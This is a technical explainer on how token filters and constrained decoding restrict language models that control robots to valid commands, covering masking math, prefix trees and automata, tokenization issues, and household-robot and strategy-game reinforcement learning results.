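# Restricting language models that control robots to valid actions

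## How a model's tokens become robot actions, and where a filter acts

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, adds one piece, and repeats. Since the early 2020s, robotics researchers have used these models to control robots. The model receives an instruction, such as "put the fruit away", often with camera images, and other software turns its output into movement. This approach is appealing because a model trained on a large amount of text already contains a lot of information about fruit, kitchens and fridges that engineers would otherwise have to build into the robot.

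A language model can write any text, but a robot can carry out only a small set of commands. When asked for an apple, the model may produce a recipe, a question, or a command for a gripper the robot does not have. At each step of generation, a token filter sets to zero the probability of any continuation that cannot lead to an allowed command, so the finished output belongs to a set defined in advance. The filter's usefulness depends on what that set contains and how the rest of the system uses the output.

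### From scores to movement

Language models process text in units called tokens, often short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. A model's vocabulary is its full set of tokens. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) tested models from seven families, with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens.

At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

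p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. With a vocabulary of three tokens whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker, each conditional on the tokens before it.

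The exponential in the formula is never zero, so every token keeps some probability. This matters for robots because training can make a bad output rare but not impossible.

Before the robot can move, a second piece of software has to translate the model's tokens into action. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) compares seven ways of building this software. In the one that is easiest to follow, the model writes the name of a skill and other code carries out the motion. For example, the tokenizer of Llama, a family of language models from Meta, turns the phrase "pick apple" into two tokens, 5839 and 26163. If the model produces those two numbers in that order, the software looks up the phrase and starts the matching routine, which finds the apple, moves the arm and closes the gripper.

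Alternatively, the model can specify the motion directly. Each dimension of movement, such as the sideways shift of the hand or the turn of the wrist, has a lower limit m and an upper limit M. Engineers divide the range between them into K equal bins and assign a token to each. Bin k runs from m + k(M − m)/K to m + (k + 1)(M − m)/K, and the decoder converts its token to the value at the bin's centre. Suppose the hand can shift from −10 to +10 centimetres and K is 20. Bin 13 then covers 3 to 4 centimetres, and the motor controller receives 3.5. An arm with seven dimensions of movement needs seven tokens for each small motion. Binning loses some precision, since 3.1 and 3.9 centimetres become the same command.

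In robotics, a policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes and is told to a probability for each action. Here the policy is a trained model. Most of what a language model can write does not correspond to any action. Szot and colleagues put the number of possible outputs at 32,000^m for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and m tokens per action. If each skill name is two tokens long, there are slightly over a billion possible outputs, and a robot with 100 skills can use only 100 of them.

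When the model's output is unusable, the software can treat it as an instruction to do nothing for one step, or it can ask the model again. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang, 2026) takes the second approach. The system lets a fine-tuned Llama model write freely, then checks the result against a grammar and a list of executable actions. If the check fails, the system sends the model a new prompt containing the error message. The advantage of this loop is that it works with models behind a commercial interface, where developers often have little control over how the software picks tokens. But Huo and colleagues had to cap the number of attempts to keep the loop from running forever, so it can end without a valid command.

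### The filter as a function

A token filter stops the model from generating unusable text. Szot and colleagues, whose household robot experiment made such filters known in robot learning, define the filter as a function M(l¹, …, lʲ⁻¹) that takes the tokens produced so far and returns a mask, a row of zeros and ones with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. An entry is 1 if the token can come next in an allowed command and 0 if it cannot.

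The filter acts between the logits and the selection of a token. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, describe a procedure that most such systems share. The software builds the mask for the current position and sets the logit of every disallowed token to minus infinity. It selects a token from what remains, then feeds that token back to the filter so that the position advances. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, softmax gives the masked tokens a probability of exactly zero and scales up the others. Masking the first token of the toy vocabulary turns 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into 0, 0.73 and 0.27. Xu and Bouyarmane write the result as

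p_c(y | prefix) = p(y | prefix) · 1[y is allowed after prefix] / Z(prefix)

The square bracket equals one for an allowed token and zero for any other, and Z is the total probability that the model assigned to the allowed tokens at that step. The probabilities of any two allowed tokens stay in the same ratio as before. The general term for this method is constrained decoding.

The model's weights stay the same, and its input doesn't indicate that the filter removed some options. At the next step, the model receives the text so far, which has continued in an allowed way.

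The mask must be recomputed after every token. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, in which an opening brace is legal as the first token but illegal halfway through a field name. According to the same announcement, a model OpenAI had trained specifically to follow complicated formats did so in 93% of cases on the company's benchmark without the mask, and in 100% with it. At 93%, a robot issuing 200 commands an hour would produce 14 unusable ones. Smaller models gained far more in tests by Koo and colleagues. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from 9% to 100% for Google's Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and from 65% to 100% for the version with 7 billion.

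The model can reason in free text first, with the filter switched on only where the command begins. Whether this helps seems to depend on the model. Xu and Bouyarmane tested both arrangements on classification tasks, where a model must pick one label from a fixed list, which is formally the same as picking one command. On the TREC question set, Qwen3-8B chose the right label 41.6% of the time when the filter applied from the first token and 63.1% when the model reasoned first. gpt-oss-20b did better with the filter on from the first token, scoring 72.9%, compared with 60.4% when it reasoned first. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) also cites several studies in which hard masking lowered performance on some tasks, so perfectly formatted output is not evidence that the content is as good as it would be without the filter.

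### Lists become trees, and grammars become automata

Suppose a robot has three allowed commands: "pick apple", "pick plum" and "open fridge". For simplicity, assume each word is one token. The usual way to turn such a list into a filter is a prefix tree, or trie, in which commands that start with the same words share a path until they differ. Each point in the tree has its own mask.

| Tokens so far | Tokens the mask allows next |
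|---|---|
| none | pick, open |
| pick | apple, plum |
| open | fridge |
| any complete command | end marker only |

During generation the software walks down the tree and looks up the mask at each point. Every branch ends in a complete command, so the model can never get stuck halfway through one. One command may be the beginning of another. If the robot also had a plain "open" command for its gripper, for example, the mask after "open" would have to allow both "fridge" and the end marker. Xu and Bouyarmane handle such cases this way.

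Filtering with a tree takes little computation. Their implementation prepared the masks for 10,000 strings in about 40 milliseconds and then found the right one in less than a microsecond per step. A robot could plausibly need that many strings, since fifty verbs combined with two hundred objects already make 10,000 commands. Commercial services allow fewer. OpenAI caps a format at 1,000 listed values, according to its current guide, *Structured Outputs*, and Xu and Bouyarmane report a practical limit of about 120 for Google's Gemini.

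A list becomes clumsy when commands have variable parts. "Move 40 cm", with any whole distance from 1 to 99, takes 99 entries, and a plan with any number of steps would take infinitely many. A grammar describes the pattern once, and for simple patterns software can compile it into a finite automaton. *Thinking Before Constraining* gives the standard five-part definition: a finite set of states Q, an alphabet of symbols Σ, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The software begins at q₀, follows δ as each token arrives, and allows the end marker only in a state in F. At each state, the mask has a 1 for every token that leads to a state from which an accepting state can still be reached.

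A prefix tree is an automaton without loops. If we add a loop to the example, so that "and" after a complete command leads back to the start, the filter accepts plans of any length, such as "pick apple and open fridge and pick plum".

A finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because its only memory is its current state. This limit matters for robot programs with loops inside loops, but not for a flat list of skills. For nested structures, Koo and colleagues add a stack, which records which brackets are still open. OpenAI chose grammars over finite automata for the same reason.

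Koo and colleagues also prove that any finished output from their filter matches the pattern. But OpenAI warns that generation can hit the token limit before the output is complete, in which case the output no longer follows the format. The receiving software therefore has to discard any output without an end marker, so that "move 40 cm" cut short to "move 4" never reaches a motor.

### One command, many ways to spell it

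Grammars describe characters, but models produce tokens, and the same characters can be split into tokens in more than one way. The word "pick" may be a single token, but the tokens "p" and "ick" also spell it. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always splits a given text the same way, and that split is called canonical. The number of other token sequences that decode to the same text grows exponentially with the text's length (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). Even a string as short as "Hello, world" has hundreds (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025). Models are trained only on canonical splits, but they give the others some probability too, because softmax never outputs a zero.

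A filter that removes some of the ways to split a command into tokens can change the robot's choice without forbidding any command. Koo and colleagues give an example with two function calls, foo(123) and bar(456), each of which the model can split in two ways. The splits of foo have scores of 0.4 and 0.2, and those of bar have 0.3 and 0.1, so foo is ahead. If the filter only allows tokens that end exactly where the grammar's symbols end, such as at a bracket, it removes the 0.4 split of foo and the 0.1 split of bar. This leaves foo with 0.2 and bar with 0.3, so bar is now ahead.

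A filter can accept every split or only the canonical one. Koo and colleagues accept every split by building an automaton that reads tokens and writes out characters, then connecting it to the automaton for the grammar. Xu and Bouyarmane do so by building their tree from single characters and working out in advance which tokens spell a path inside it, so "pick", "pi" and "p" are all legal at the start. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system for household robot plans, accepts only the canonical split because its mathematics requires exactly one token sequence for each sequence of actions. This restriction is milder than the one in the foo and bar example, since the model was trained on canonical splits, and in the "Hello, world" case of Vieira and colleagues the canonical split was also the most probable. For two-word skill names the difference is probably small.

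Banning tokens is riskier than listing allowed token sequences, because a model can spell a banned word with other tokens. Setting the probability of the token "knife" to zero doesn't stop a model from producing "kn" and then "ife". If a list of allowed sequences omits one way of splitting a word into tokens, the filter only excludes the small probability the model gave to that split.

### Three commands and a knife

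The three-command robot shows how masking affects a model's choice. If a person asks it to help with a fruit salad, the model might give "pick" a probability of 0.10 as the first token, "open" 0.05, and all other text together 0.85. After "pick", it gives "apple" 0.2, "plum" 0.1 and "knife" 0.7. After "open", it gives "fridge" 0.9.

At the first step, the mask leaves "pick" and "open", which have a combined probability of 0.15. Dividing each probability by that total gives 0.67 for "pick" and 0.33 for "open". After "pick", the mask removes "knife". "Apple" is twice as likely as "plum", so their probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. After "open", "fridge" is the only choice, so its probability becomes 1. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the last column.

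| Output | Model alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| pick apple | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| pick plum | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| open fridge | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| pick knife | 0.07 | 0 |
| anything else | 0.855 | 0 |

The robot receives a usable command 7.5% of the time without the filter and every time with it. But the model's most probable command was "pick knife", and the filter moved the model to a different command without reporting the original one. In doing so, it also put "pick apple" ahead of "open fridge", reversing the model's own ranking.

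Renormalising also hides how little probability the model gave the allowed options. If "pick" and "open" had started at 0.0001 and 0.00005, the last column would be the same. The other 0.85 might have gone to the start of "Sorry, there is no fruit here", and the robot would still reach for an apple. The lost information is easy to recover because the calculation already includes Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens (0.15 at the first step, 0.3 after "pick"). A designer could log Z and have the system call a person when it drops very low.

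A robot behind a filter can refuse or stop only if the list contains a command for that. Chat systems have had the same problem because a refusal does not fit a format meant for data, so OpenAI gave refusals a separate field outside the format. OpenAI also warns in its guide that a model will always try to fit the format and may invent content if the input is unrelated to it. For such cases, it suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence. The equivalent for a robot is a command such as "stop" or "do nothing".

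If "stop" is added to the list and 0.10 of the 0.85 was on that word, the allowed tokens hold 0.25 at the first step. The command is then "stop" with probability 0.40, "pick apple" with 0.27, "open fridge" with 0.20 and "pick plum" with 0.13. Adding "stop" helps only to the extent that the model puts probability on that exact word. The filter still sets the probability of a refusal that starts with "Sorry" to zero, so the prompt or the training has to establish "stop" as the way to decline.

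### Well-formed, applicable and permitted

"Valid" is a slippery word in this field, and it covers at least three different properties of a command.

A command is well-formed if it decodes to something the robot's software recognises. For the robot above, "open fridge" is well-formed and "kindly open the fridge" is not. A well-formed command is applicable if its preconditions hold in the present situation. For example, "open fridge" is applicable when the door is shut and the gripper is free. A command is permitted if the stated safety rules allow it in the present situation. For a robot that does have a knife skill, "pick knife" may be well-formed and applicable, with the knife on the counter and the gripper empty, while a rule forbids it because a child is in the room.

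A filter needs progressively more information to check whether a command is well-formed, applicable and permitted. It can check that a command is well-formed from the tokens alone, which are all that the function M receives. Whether the command is applicable also depends on the state of the world, so the filter must keep some record of which doors are open and what the robot is holding. To check permission, the filter needs the rules, usually the state, and sometimes the history of the robot's actions.

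Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured how often a robot's plan fails even though its commands are well-formed. In their standard example, the model tries to put a plate in a dishwasher while the door is closed. They ran 100 simulated household tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without any filter, 1% of its plans could run from start to finish. A filter for the form of the commands left that figure at 1%, because most of the raw output was already well-formed. When the filter also tracked preconditions, all of the plans could run, but only 47% achieved the goal. The guarantee covers only the preconditions that the researchers encoded, and it depends on an accurate record of the robot's surroundings. If a person shuts the dishwasher and the robot doesn't detect it, the filter will still allow the model to load a plate.

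*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) checks whether actions are permitted under rules for a robot's movement, such as staying out of certain regions or not entering one region before visiting another. The token for "move forward" is harmless in the middle of a corridor but breaks a rule at the threshold of a forbidden room. Because the token alone doesn't show whether the move is allowed, the filter uses a dynamics model, a function that predicts the robot's next state from its present state and action.

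A fixed list of commands can enforce permission only crudely. Leaving out "pick knife" forbids it at all times, even when a cook asks for the knife and nobody else is nearby. The same list allows "open fridge" even when the door is already open. Most commercial tools also check only form. The strict mode described in Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees that a model's calls to outside programs have valid names and correctly structured inputs. Such a call is the modern version of a well-formed skill command. Among the robot systems, the filter of Szot and colleagues enforces well-formed commands, Meta-Ctrl also requires commands to be applicable, and SafeDec tries to enforce permitted ones, but only works when it predicts the robot's movement correctly.

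## The token filter in a household robot experiment

The main evidence that a token filter helps a robot learn comes from a simulated house. In a 2024 study at Apple and Georgia Tech, Szot and colleagues looked for the best way to connect a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, to a robot's actions. The study covered 114 tasks in five simulated environments. The model learned by copying demonstrations in four environments and by trial and error in the fifth, Language Rearrangement. In Language Rearrangement, a model that wrote its commands in words learned nothing unless a filter restricted its output.

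### Tidying a house by trial and error

In Language Rearrangement, a simulated robot moves objects around a house in response to a written request. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the task and a robot policy called LLaRP. The requests range from plain ones, such as putting an apple in the fridge, to indirect ones, such as asking for something sweet and healthy to eat. The robot trains on 150,000 tasks and is tested on 1,000 others in houses it has never seen. It has a camera on its head but no map, so it often has to search several tables and drawers before it finds what it needs.

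At each step the model chooses one of 70 skills, such as pick(apple), navigate(left counter) or open(fridge), but it doesn't control the arm. If the robot can carry out the skill, the simulator jumps straight to the result, so an apple within reach teleports into the gripper. This lets the researchers study the choice of commands separately from the movement, but it also means that the robot never fumbles or spills anything. An episode ends in failure after 32 steps.

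The 2024 study used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers trained only about 140 million parameters, most of them in small add-ons to the language model and the rest in the parts that compress the camera images and produce actions. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, gets a numerical reward, and is trained to make actions that received more reward than expected more likely. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much one update can change the policy. Copying an expert was impractical because the benchmark came without demonstrations, and a planner that already knows where everything is doesn't show a robot how to search.

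In the LLaRP paper, Szot and colleagues define the reward at each step as

r = 10·[task completed] + 5·[subgoal reached] − 0.1·[inapplicable skill] − 0.01

Each bracket equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. In the task with the apple and the fridge, the subgoals include picking up the apple and, if necessary, opening the door. The final term is a small penalty for every step, which encourages the robot to finish quickly.

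### Words, digits or a new output layer

Szot and colleagues compared three ways for the model to name a skill. In the first, the model writes meaningful words, such as "pick apple". In the second, it writes an arbitrary digit in place of each word token, so "pick apple" becomes "5 3". This keeps the number of tokens the same but removes the meaning.

The third method, used by LLaRP, bypasses the vocabulary. A small new network reads the model's internal state and gives each of the 70 skills a score. The model can only choose one of these skills, so every command is well-formed without a filter. However, the new network starts with random weights, so before training, its score for "pick apple" has nothing to do with apples.

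Expressing actions in words makes use of what the model has already learned about apples and fridges, and it requires no new output parameters. But it also means the model can again output any token in its vocabulary, including those that don't form valid actions, so the researchers added the token filter.

### One in fifteen million

Szot and colleagues justify the filter by the number of possible outputs, 32,000^m for m tokens per action. With two tokens per action, 70 of about a billion possible outputs are valid commands, or about one in 15 million. If the model chose tokens uniformly at random, it would produce one or two valid commands in 20 million steps. Longer skill names make valid commands even rarer, since each extra token multiplies the number of possible outputs by 32,000.

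The count is correct, but it greatly overstates the difficulty for a model that has already learned language. LLaVA does not choose tokens uniformly. Its prompt describes it as a home robot assistant and lists the kinds of action, 33 objects and 12 places to put them. With "pick" and "apple" in those lists, LLaVA will give "pick apple" a much higher probability than one in a billion. Even if all valid commands together had a probability of only 0.1%, the model would produce one about every thousand steps, or about once in 31 full episodes.

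Results from the LLaRP paper support this. Szot and colleagues gave existing language models a similar list of actions, some rules and worked examples, but did not train them on the task. A LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters completed 12% of the test tasks, and ChatGPT, which received feedback on failed actions, completed 22%. Completing a task usually takes several usable commands, so these models often wrote them.

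LLaVA had a harder start than those models because it was much smaller, its prompt contained no worked examples, and its camera images passed through a compression layer that had to be learned during training. It may have written very few valid commands at first. The 2024 study doesn't report how many, although counting them over the first few thousand unfiltered steps would have been easy and would have given a measured figure to replace the one-in-15-million one.

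### Results with and without the filter

With the filter on, the model that wrote words completed 51% of the test tasks, compared with 42% for the model with a separate output layer and 27% for the model that wrote digits. (The paper's text gives the gap between words and digits as 14 points, but its full results show 24.) The test tasks are grouped by how they differ from the training instructions.

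| Instructions | Words | Digits | Separate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 94% | 72% | 99% |
| All new instructions | 51% | 27% | 42% |
| Reworded | 92% | 74% | 92% |
| With irrelevant text added | 66% | 20% | 32% |
| Three objects to move, not one or two | 80% | 21% | 47% |
| Object described by its appearance | 31% | 10% | 26% |
| "All" of a kind of object | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Place described by its position | 0% | 2% | 8% |

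Words did no better than the separate layer on the training instructions or on reworded ones. About three quarters of their nine-point overall lead comes from two groups, the instructions with irrelevant text and those with three objects. Digits did worse than the separate layer in almost every group, perhaps because the model had to unlearn what "5" and "3" normally mean. The digit results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 12 points across two training runs.

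The model also learned faster with words. Its training performance levelled off after about 20 million steps, compared with up to 70 million with the separate layer. When Szot and colleagues removed the filter and let the model write any words, its success rate did not improve during training.

Every number in the separate layer's row of results, including the standard deviations, is identical to the row for LLaRP in the 2023 paper, so the researchers probably copied the old results. LLaRP had a different base model (LLaMA-7B), a different image encoder and a lower camera resolution, and some of the nine-point difference between words and the separate layer may come from those changes. The caption also gives 20 million training steps for every row, but the separate layer takes up to 70 million to level off, so its 99% score on the training instructions is hard to explain if training stopped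 at 20 million. If the learning curve for the separate layer came from the old runs too, the speed comparison has the same weakness.

The researchers also trained all three versions on the same 5,000 demonstrations from BabyAI, a game in which an agent moves around a small grid. The version that used words reached 40%, the one with a separate layer about 32% and the one that used digits about 29%. The ranking was the same as in the house, which suggests that the advantage of words is real.

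The comparison with and without the filter does not depend on the LLaRP numbers. Both versions wrote words, but the one with the filter reached 51% and the one without it didn't learn. Two training runs are enough to make a difference that large convincing for this model in this environment, but they don't establish that a language model can't learn robot commands without a filter.

One untested alternative to the filter is a penalty for unusable text. The standard reward already deducts 0.1 for a skill the robot can't carry out, but Szot and colleagues don't state whether the deduction also applied to text that matched no skill. If it didn't, the model had little reason to prefer an inapplicable command to unrelated text. If it did, a larger penalty might still have worked better. Another option is a warm start, in which the model copies some correct commands before it begins trial and error.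 A few thousand examples could plausibly teach a model to write "pick apple" instead of a sentence about apples. The study reports neither comparison, so it shows that a filter beat no filter, but not whether a filter beats other ways of teaching the format.

The study measured only whether the robot completed the instruction, not whether it did so safely. The authors consider the success rates too low for real robots in settings where safety matters. The 33 objects include a knife and a pair of scissors. Because the filter depends only on the list of skills, it allows "pick knife" at every step in every house.

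### Commands that the robot cannot carry out

A command can pass the filter and still fail because the skill's preconditions aren't met. The LLaRP paper, by Szot and colleagues, gives these preconditions. The robot can pick up an object only if its gripper is empty and the object is nearby and not inside something closed. It can place an object only if it is holding one and is near the chosen surface. It can open something only if that thing is closed, and close it only if it is open. Navigation succeeds whenever the destination exists in the house.

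The list of 70 skills stays the same at every step, so most of them cannot be used at any given moment. If the model chooses one of these, nothing happens in the house, the robot loses one of its 32 steps and 0.1 of reward, and the model tries again. The penalty is small, and the model can learn the skills' preconditions from these mistakes.

A stricter version of the experiment ended the episode as soon as the robot chose an inapplicable skill, and required the robot to give a stop command when it had finished. LLaRP's success fell from 42% to 28% on new instructions and from 99% to 56% on the training instructions, though the policy was still improving after 700 million steps. The stricter version had only one training run and changed two rules at once, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from each rule. LLaRP could output only well-formed skills in both versions, but this did not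 prevent the drop.

Attempting a skill that doesn't apply to the current situation can cause problems outside a simulator. A gripper that closes on empty air loses time, and one that tries to put a plate into a closed cupboard may break the plate. The filter would need a record of the robot's surroundings to mask such skills too, and it doesn't have one.

Researchers still use the benchmark, and some recent work addresses this problem with methods other than the filter. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) keeps the rule that skills run only when their preconditions hold, and adds a verifier that checks candidate actions before the robot commits to one. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) replaces the camera images with a written description of what the robot is holding, which piece of furniture it is facing and what is on that furniture. A model given this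 description doesn't have to infer from images whether its gripper is empty, and a filter for applicable commands could use much of the same information.

### Later agents that kept the filter

Several members of the same team then built the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), a single model that controls robot arms, a household robot, video games and phone apps (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024, *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*). They first trained it to copy 2.2 million successful episodes, 150,000 of them from Language Rearrangement. Then they trained it further with PPO in three of the environments, including Language Rearrangement.

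During PPO, GEA uses constrained decoding to limit the model to each environment's actions. For the household robot, these are phrases such as "pick apple", and for robot arms they are special tokens that stand for movements. PPO also includes a reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. GEA rescales this reward for each environment because a policy with many allowed actions can spread its choices more widely than one with few.

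On Language Rearrangement, GEA completed 15.5% of the test tasks after copying demonstrations and 50.0% after PPO. Trial and error may not account for all of the increase, because for this task the researchers also extended the model's memory from 3 camera images to 16 in the second stage. The earlier model, which trained on this task alone, scored about the same, at 51%.

Unlike the model in the earlier study, GEA was trained on demonstrations before PPO began. These contained only valid commands, so it had probably already learned the format. Running PPO from that point without the filter would test whether a model still needs the filter after learning the format. The main experiments in the GEA paper vary the training data, the base model and the learning method, but not the filter. They do show that the filter can't replace demonstrations. In a task where a robot picks up a named object,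 the base model succeeded 57% of the time after training on demonstrations alone and 83% after reinforcement learning was added. Reinforcement learning alone did not reach 57%.

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, applied the token filter to a robot that can ask questions. A person asks for "the cup" in a house with several cups, and the robot has to find out which one they mean. The robot has 116 skills and can also ask about an object's appearance, location or size. A grammar defines which outputs the filter allows.

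This model's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens, and the researchers again argue from the number of possible outputs, which is 151,646^m for m tokens. The command "pick red bowl" takes three tokens. If every skill took three, a random output would be valid about once in 30 trillion tries. By this measure, the robot's problem is two million times harder than the earlier one, mostly because its commands are one token longer. The household chores are hardly any different, which is another reason not to treat the count as a measure of how hard learning is.

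Commands of different lengths created a new difficulty. Long questions get lower probabilities than short skills, because more token probabilities go into the product. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token skill gets 0.125 and a nine-token question about 0.002. Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore divide the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens:

log P(a) = (1/m) Σᵢ log p(uᵢ)

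Here uᵢ is the i-th token of action a, and its probability is conditional on the tokens before it. Both actions in the example now score 0.5. The scores no longer add up to one across all actions, so they aren't true probabilities, but the researchers found that the change made training more stable.

The finished robot completed 89.8% of tasks in new houses. When the researchers removed asking questions from its list of actions and retrained it, it completed 33.7%, slightly less than a program that picked one of the matching objects at random (37.3%). A filter's usefulness is therefore limited by which actions are on its list.

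The reward mattered just as much. The full reward included credit for subgoals and for useful questions, which a second language model had worked out in advance. With credit for subgoals but not for questions, the success rate in new houses was 34.9%. With only a reward for finishing the task and a small penalty per step, it was zero. In that last case, the model learned nothing even though the filter limited its output to skills and questions the robot could use, because the filter gave no information about which of them were worth trying.

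### Rewarding the format instead of enforcing it

Outside robotics, many researchers train language models by reinforcement learning without a filter. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes systems that keep the full vocabulary and reward the model for correct calls to search engines and calculators, or for code that runs. The survey describes this approach as simple and flexible, but notes that the model must learn to produce valid output from the reward alone. These systems show that a model can learn a format through reward, at least when the reward checks the format directly and the model sometimes produces it correctly.

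*RoboAlign* (2026) also rewards the model for following a required format. It first trains the model to produce tokens that stand for small arm movements, then trains it to reason in text before producing them. The reward in the second stage is the average of two numbers. The first is one if the output follows the required reasoning format and zero if it doesn't. The second is the share of the correct movement sequence that the model reproduces before its first mistake. For example, if the model gets the first six of ten tokens right and the seventh wrong, the second number is 0.6, and the reward is 0.8 if the format is correct.

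RoboAlign's model therefore receives some reward for a partly right answer and more for a nearly right one. It also starts reinforcement learning after supervised training on the same kind of token. The unfiltered model in the 2024 household experiment had neither advantage, since it had no demonstrations to start from and "pick the apple" received no more reward than unrelated text.

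## Why removing invalid actions speeds learning, and what the model then fails to learn

Game-playing models face a problem similar to that of the household robot that learned nothing without a filter, because the rules make most moves illegal at any given moment. Game researchers filter out the illegal moves, which they call invalid action masking. Their networks are small and each action is a single choice, not a string of tokens, so a person can follow one update by hand. In this literature, a valid action is usually an applicable one, although some researchers also require it to satisfy safety rules.

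### One update, with and without a mask

PPO, the algorithm that trained the household robot, belongs to a family called policy gradient methods. They adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the expected reward J, and they estimate that direction as

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ, and Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from that step on, with later rewards usually counting for less. ∇ means the slopes with respect to each parameter, and E means the average over many episodes. Updating the parameters with this formula makes an action more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed it. Most programs replace Gₜ with the advantage, which is how much better the result was than the average from that state.

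*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a small example. A policy has four actions, each with a logit of 1 and therefore a probability of 0.25. Any action ends the game with a reward of 1. Suppose the policy draws the first action. The derivative of the log-probability of that action is 1 − p with respect to its own logit and −p with respect to each other logit, where p is the probability of the action the logit belongs to. With a reward of 1, the policy gradient is therefore [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25].

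If the third action is invalid, the mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, and the other three actions each get a probability of 0.33. If the policy draws the first action again, the gradient is [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. The third entry is zero, so the update doesn't change the invalid action's logit.

Without the mask, the policy would draw the third action a quarter of the time. In a real game that draw would earn a reward of zero, which produces no update, so the step is wasted. A penalty of 0.1 would produce the gradient [0.025, 0.025, −0.075, 0.025]. This pushes the policy away from the invalid action, but equally towards the other three, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

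Huang and Ontañón prove that masking still yields a true policy gradient, even though a rule from outside the network changes the probabilities. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is the softmax that follows. The masked probabilities are therefore a differentiable function of the parameters, which is all the policy gradient theorem requires. The gradient is that of the masked policy, which is the one that acts in the game, and the proof doesn't cover how the network would behave without its mask.

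### Masks against penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in µRTS, a simplified strategy game in which workers carry resources back to a base. The agent got one point when a worker collected a resource and another when the worker delivered it. Games lasted at most 200 steps. At each step the agent selected a unit by naming its square on the map, then gave it an order. Usually only two squares held a unit that the agent could command, so a randomly chosen square was valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

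The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so the agent could still give a unit an order that the unit couldn't carry out. Other agents had no mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. All of them trained with PPO for 500,000 steps. The table gives the average return over four runs.

| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training | Mask used for choosing but not for updating |
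|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 40.0 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 40.0 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 38.5 |

With the mask, the agent found its first point within 250 to 400 steps on every map. Agents with penalties kept up only on the smallest map, and only when the penalty was 0.01. On the three larger maps they took between 2,000 and 17,000 steps to find a first point, and they finished with one point or less. (For the 0.01 penalty on the 10×10 map, the paper's text gives 3.43% of training time to the first reward. The results table gives 1.57%, and lists 3.43% for the penalty of 1.)

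The penalties taught most of these agents which actions were invalid. On the 24×24 map, the agent with no penalty chose an empty square on 198 of 200 steps, while the agents penalized 0.01 or 0.1 points almost never did. But the penalized agents still earned almost no reward. They had probably learned to give a valid unit the game's order to do nothing, which avoids every penalty. An agent that receives hundreds of penalties before its first reward can learn to stop exploring.

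The game results suggest that a larger penalty for unusable text, one untested alternative to the household robot's filter, might not have worked. But the game agents started with random weights, so one in 288 may have been a harder start for them than one in 15 million was for a pretrained language model.

Masks can speed up learning even when most actions are relevant. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking to continuous actions, such as motor commands. In its Seeker task, about 70% of the action range was relevant on average, and agents learned significantly faster with every type of mask than without one. However, computing a continuous mask can be slow. In a simulated walking task, one type multiplied computation time by 1.6 and another by about 170.

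### Using the same mask in the update

Training software must apply the mask both when the policy chooses an action and later, when the program computes that action's probability for the update. The second use is easy to forget. Huang and Ontañón left it out on purpose, and the last column of the table shows the results. In the four-action example, this mistake would mean drawing the first action from the masked probabilities and then applying the unmasked gradient, [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. A good result would lower the invalid action's logit and a bad result would raise it, although the policy never tried that action.

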